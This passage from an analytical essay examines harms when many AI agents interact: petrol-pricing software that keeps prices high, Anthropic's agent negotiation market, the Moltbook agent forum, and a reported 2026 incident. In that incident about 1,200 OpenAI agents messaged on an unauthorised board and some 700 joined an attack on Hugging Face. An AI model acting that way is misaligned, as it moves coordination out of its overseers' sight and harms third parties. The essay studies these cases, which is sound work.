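Clark and Ershov give a similar figure for the final version, almost 40 per cent, in markets of two or three stations where every station had adopted. The exact size is uncertain because only about 100 of the nearly 1,300 two-station markets in the draft had two adopters. The standard error implies a 95 per cent range of roughly 10 to 66 per cent.

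### Software that does what its owner wants

Margins rose slowly. In the draft, they were 0.6 cents per litre higher in the first six months after both stations had adopted, 1.2 cents higher in the next six, and 3.9 cents higher after a year. Only the last increase is clearly different from zero. The slow rise is roughly what one would expect if the programs had to learn by experience that price cuts are unprofitable.

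Once both stations had adopted, the chance that one would respond to the other's price cut within five minutes rose by 18 percentage points, with no comparable change for price rises. Before adoption, the station that usually charged more had undercut its rival on about one day in ten, but this practically stopped after both adopted.

The earlier prisoner's dilemma shows why a fast response matters if the payoffs are hourly profits, a high price is cooperation and a low price is defection. Both stations earn 2 an hour at the high price. A station that cuts its price earns 3 an hour until its rival matches the cut, and then both earn 1 an hour until they raise their prices again, say 90 minutes after the first cut. If the rival takes an hour to respond, the first station gains 1 point in that hour and loses half a point in the last 30 minutes, so the cut is worth making. If the rival responds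 in five minutes, the first station gains less than 0.1 points and loses about 1.4.

Software that maximises its owner's profit will therefore leave the price high. It can do this without deceiving its owner, ignoring instructions or communicating with the rival's software. An owner who checked the program would find it doing what they had paid for. Drivers pay more because none of the software is designed to serve their interests.

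Buyers in the simulated markets where language models kept prices high lost for the same reason. Solving robust delegation would make each program serve its station more reliably, but it would not help the drivers.

Assad and colleagues considered two other explanations, but the margins they observed fit neither. If the programs had failed to learn how to compete, margins should have been high at first and fallen later. If faster software raised prices by giving one station an advantage over a slower rival, margins should have risen when only one station adopted it.

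Assad and colleagues never saw the programs and couldn't tell how often people overrode them, although one vendor claimed that 80 to 90 per cent of owners left the default operation alone. Another vendor, a2i Systems, told them it had never been active in Germany, contrary to a trade magazine's report that its product was on sale there. The researchers also state that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any software company or brand they mention.

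They also couldn't tell whether neighbouring stations had bought the same product, which affects how to classify the case. Two stations with different programs are two principals with two systems, whereas two stations that send their data to one program could be two principals sharing a system. Clark and Ershov warn that a shared program could act as a hub, collecting information from every station and using it to coordinate them.

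### Shared data and the courts

*Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2025) studies a petrol market in which an antitrust settlement left one company without detailed, frequent data on its rivals' prices, while the others kept theirs. Competition weakened, although one might expect prices to fall when rivals share less data. Byrne and colleagues explain this as a form of commitment, like throwing out the steering wheel in a game of Chicken. Presumably, a company that can't follow its rivals' prices closely can't respond quickly to them, so the rivals can count on its price staying where it is. The study is about data rather than AI, but it suggests that regulators could weaken competition by restricting only one company's software.

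Courts usually look for an agreement between sellers. Clark and Ershov point out that programs can learn to keep prices high without the companies communicating, and that a company adopting such a program independently would not break competition law in most countries.

An American appeals court reached a similar conclusion about hotels in Las Vegas. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), Judge Bea wrote that the plaintiffs did not state a claim when they alleged that competing hotels had independently licensed software that recommended prices. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) reads the ruling to mean that competitors don't break the law merely by each deciding to adopt similar tools, but adds that the US Department of Justice has taken a tougher position. The court decided whether the complaint described an offence, so its ruling is not evidence on whether the software raised room prices.

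California has gone further than the federal courts. Since January 2026, state law has prohibited using or distributing a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. In June 2026, three drivers sued the software company Kalibrate and about a dozen other companies, including Walmart and 7-Eleven, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gas giants use AI to raise prices, lawsuit says* (2026). Kalibrate denies the allegations.

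The complaint is more specific than the German study. According to Popular Information's *Gas stations are using AI to inflate prices, new lawsuit alleges*, the drivers claim that stations using the software charge 6 to 30 cents more per gallon, and that the software has a feature for starting or joining a price rise across an area. Berg (2026), in *Wawa, Speedway, Others Accused Of AI Gas Price-Fixing*, reported a similar lawsuit in Pennsylvania in November.

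No court has yet tested these accusations. Even if the price difference is real, the software may not have caused it, since the German adopters already differed from other stations before adopting it. But courts can order companies to hand over records, so the lawsuits could eventually reveal who uses the software and what data it combines, which Assad and colleagues could only infer.

### Claude agents that trade for colleagues

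Language-model agents can describe goods, haggle and agree on terms, while pricing programs only set prices. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a small market in which such agents did all of this for different people. In December 2025, Anthropic recruited 69 of its employees and gave each a budget of $100. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and then a separate Claude agent for each person negotiated for a week without asking for approval.

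The agents agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Most participants were satisfied, although one ended up with a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market at the same time. In two of the four versions, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had a 50 per cent chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. On average, the same item sold for $2.68 more if Opus represented the seller and $2.45 less if it represented the buyer. These differences are substantial given the median price of $12. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect.

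This case involves many principals and many systems, and the principals' interests conflict directly because every extra dollar for the seller comes from the buyer. Haiku could follow its owner's wishes perfectly and still get a worse price because it was a worse negotiator. Making both agents more faithful to their owners would not determine what the price should be.

Anthropic warns that people with weaker agents might not notice their disadvantage. Participants rated deals made by Opus and Haiku as almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 is balanced. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in another, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. This is weak evidence either way, because a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time if people had no preference.

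Project Deal used random assignment, so it has the control group that the petrol study lacks, but it is less realistic. Goods were exchanged in only one market, where all the agents used Opus. The price differences between the models therefore come from markets in which no goods changed hands, though participants didn't know this when they rated the results. The participants were volunteers from one company who had reason to stay on good terms, so agents for two firms in a dispute might behave quite differently. The company was also reporting on its own product.

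### A forum for other people's agents

Moltbook, launched in late January 2026, is a forum similar to Reddit where AI agents post, comment and vote. According to *Let There Be Claws* (2026), it reported more than 1.5 million agent sign-ups by 2 February.

Researchers disagree about who took part in Moltbook. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes a society of agents with no human users in the interaction, while *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) describes both agents and humans as explicit participants. *Let There Be Claws* is more cautious, arguing that public records can't determine how much of the early activity came from the agents themselves and how much from people prompting them. Moltbook also had security problems, and *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a report by the security company Wiz that calls it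 a network "any human can control".

*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 agents for about a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of particular communities and enforced those norms on others. It is hard to tell whether the agents learned to do this from one another, because an owner who told an agent to win votes could produce much of the same behaviour. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) argues that more direct measures of interaction don't support calling the agents social in the ordinary sense.

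Moltbook is better evidence that agents belonging to many people now interact in public than of how they handle conflict. Outsiders don't know what each owner wanted, so they can't tell whether an agent served its owner or whether two owners' interests conflicted. An agent also loses little by making a bad comment, unlike a petrol station that sets a bad price. Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026 and may have private records that would answer some of these questions.

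### Many agents with one developer

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged messages on a board that the company had not authorised. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

All of the agents in this incident belonged to one developer. Hugging Face was a victim and had no agent in the group. The incident is therefore evidence about interaction among many agents, but not about strategic interaction between their principals.

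The distinction affects which research would help. If every agent had reliably done what OpenAI wanted, none would have joined the attack. The table applies the same test to the other cases.

| Case | Principals | AI systems | Would aligning each system with its own principal prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol pricing | Many | Many, or fewer if rivals share software | No, because drivers are not principals |
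| Project Deal | 69 | 69 agents per market | No, because a better negotiator still gets a better price |
| Moltbook | Many, often unidentified | Many | Unclear, because the owners' wishes are unknown |
| Hugging Face incident | One | About 1,200 | Yes |

"Yes" in the last row doesn't mean that testing each agent alone would have been enough. The experiments with teams showed that an agent that behaves well alone may behave differently in a group. Even with a single principal, a developer would therefore have the many-agent problem of establishing that each agent stays aligned while in contact with hundreds of others.

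These cases are a poor guide to how common each kind of harm is, because they became public for different reasons. Germany requires petrol stations to publish their prices, Anthropic chose to describe its own market, and METR's investigators worked at OpenAI's premises after an attack on another company. Two firms whose agents negotiate privately have no similar reason to publish the record. If the agents fail to reach a deal that would have benefited both, each firm may assume it was an ordinary failed negotiation and never look for the cause.
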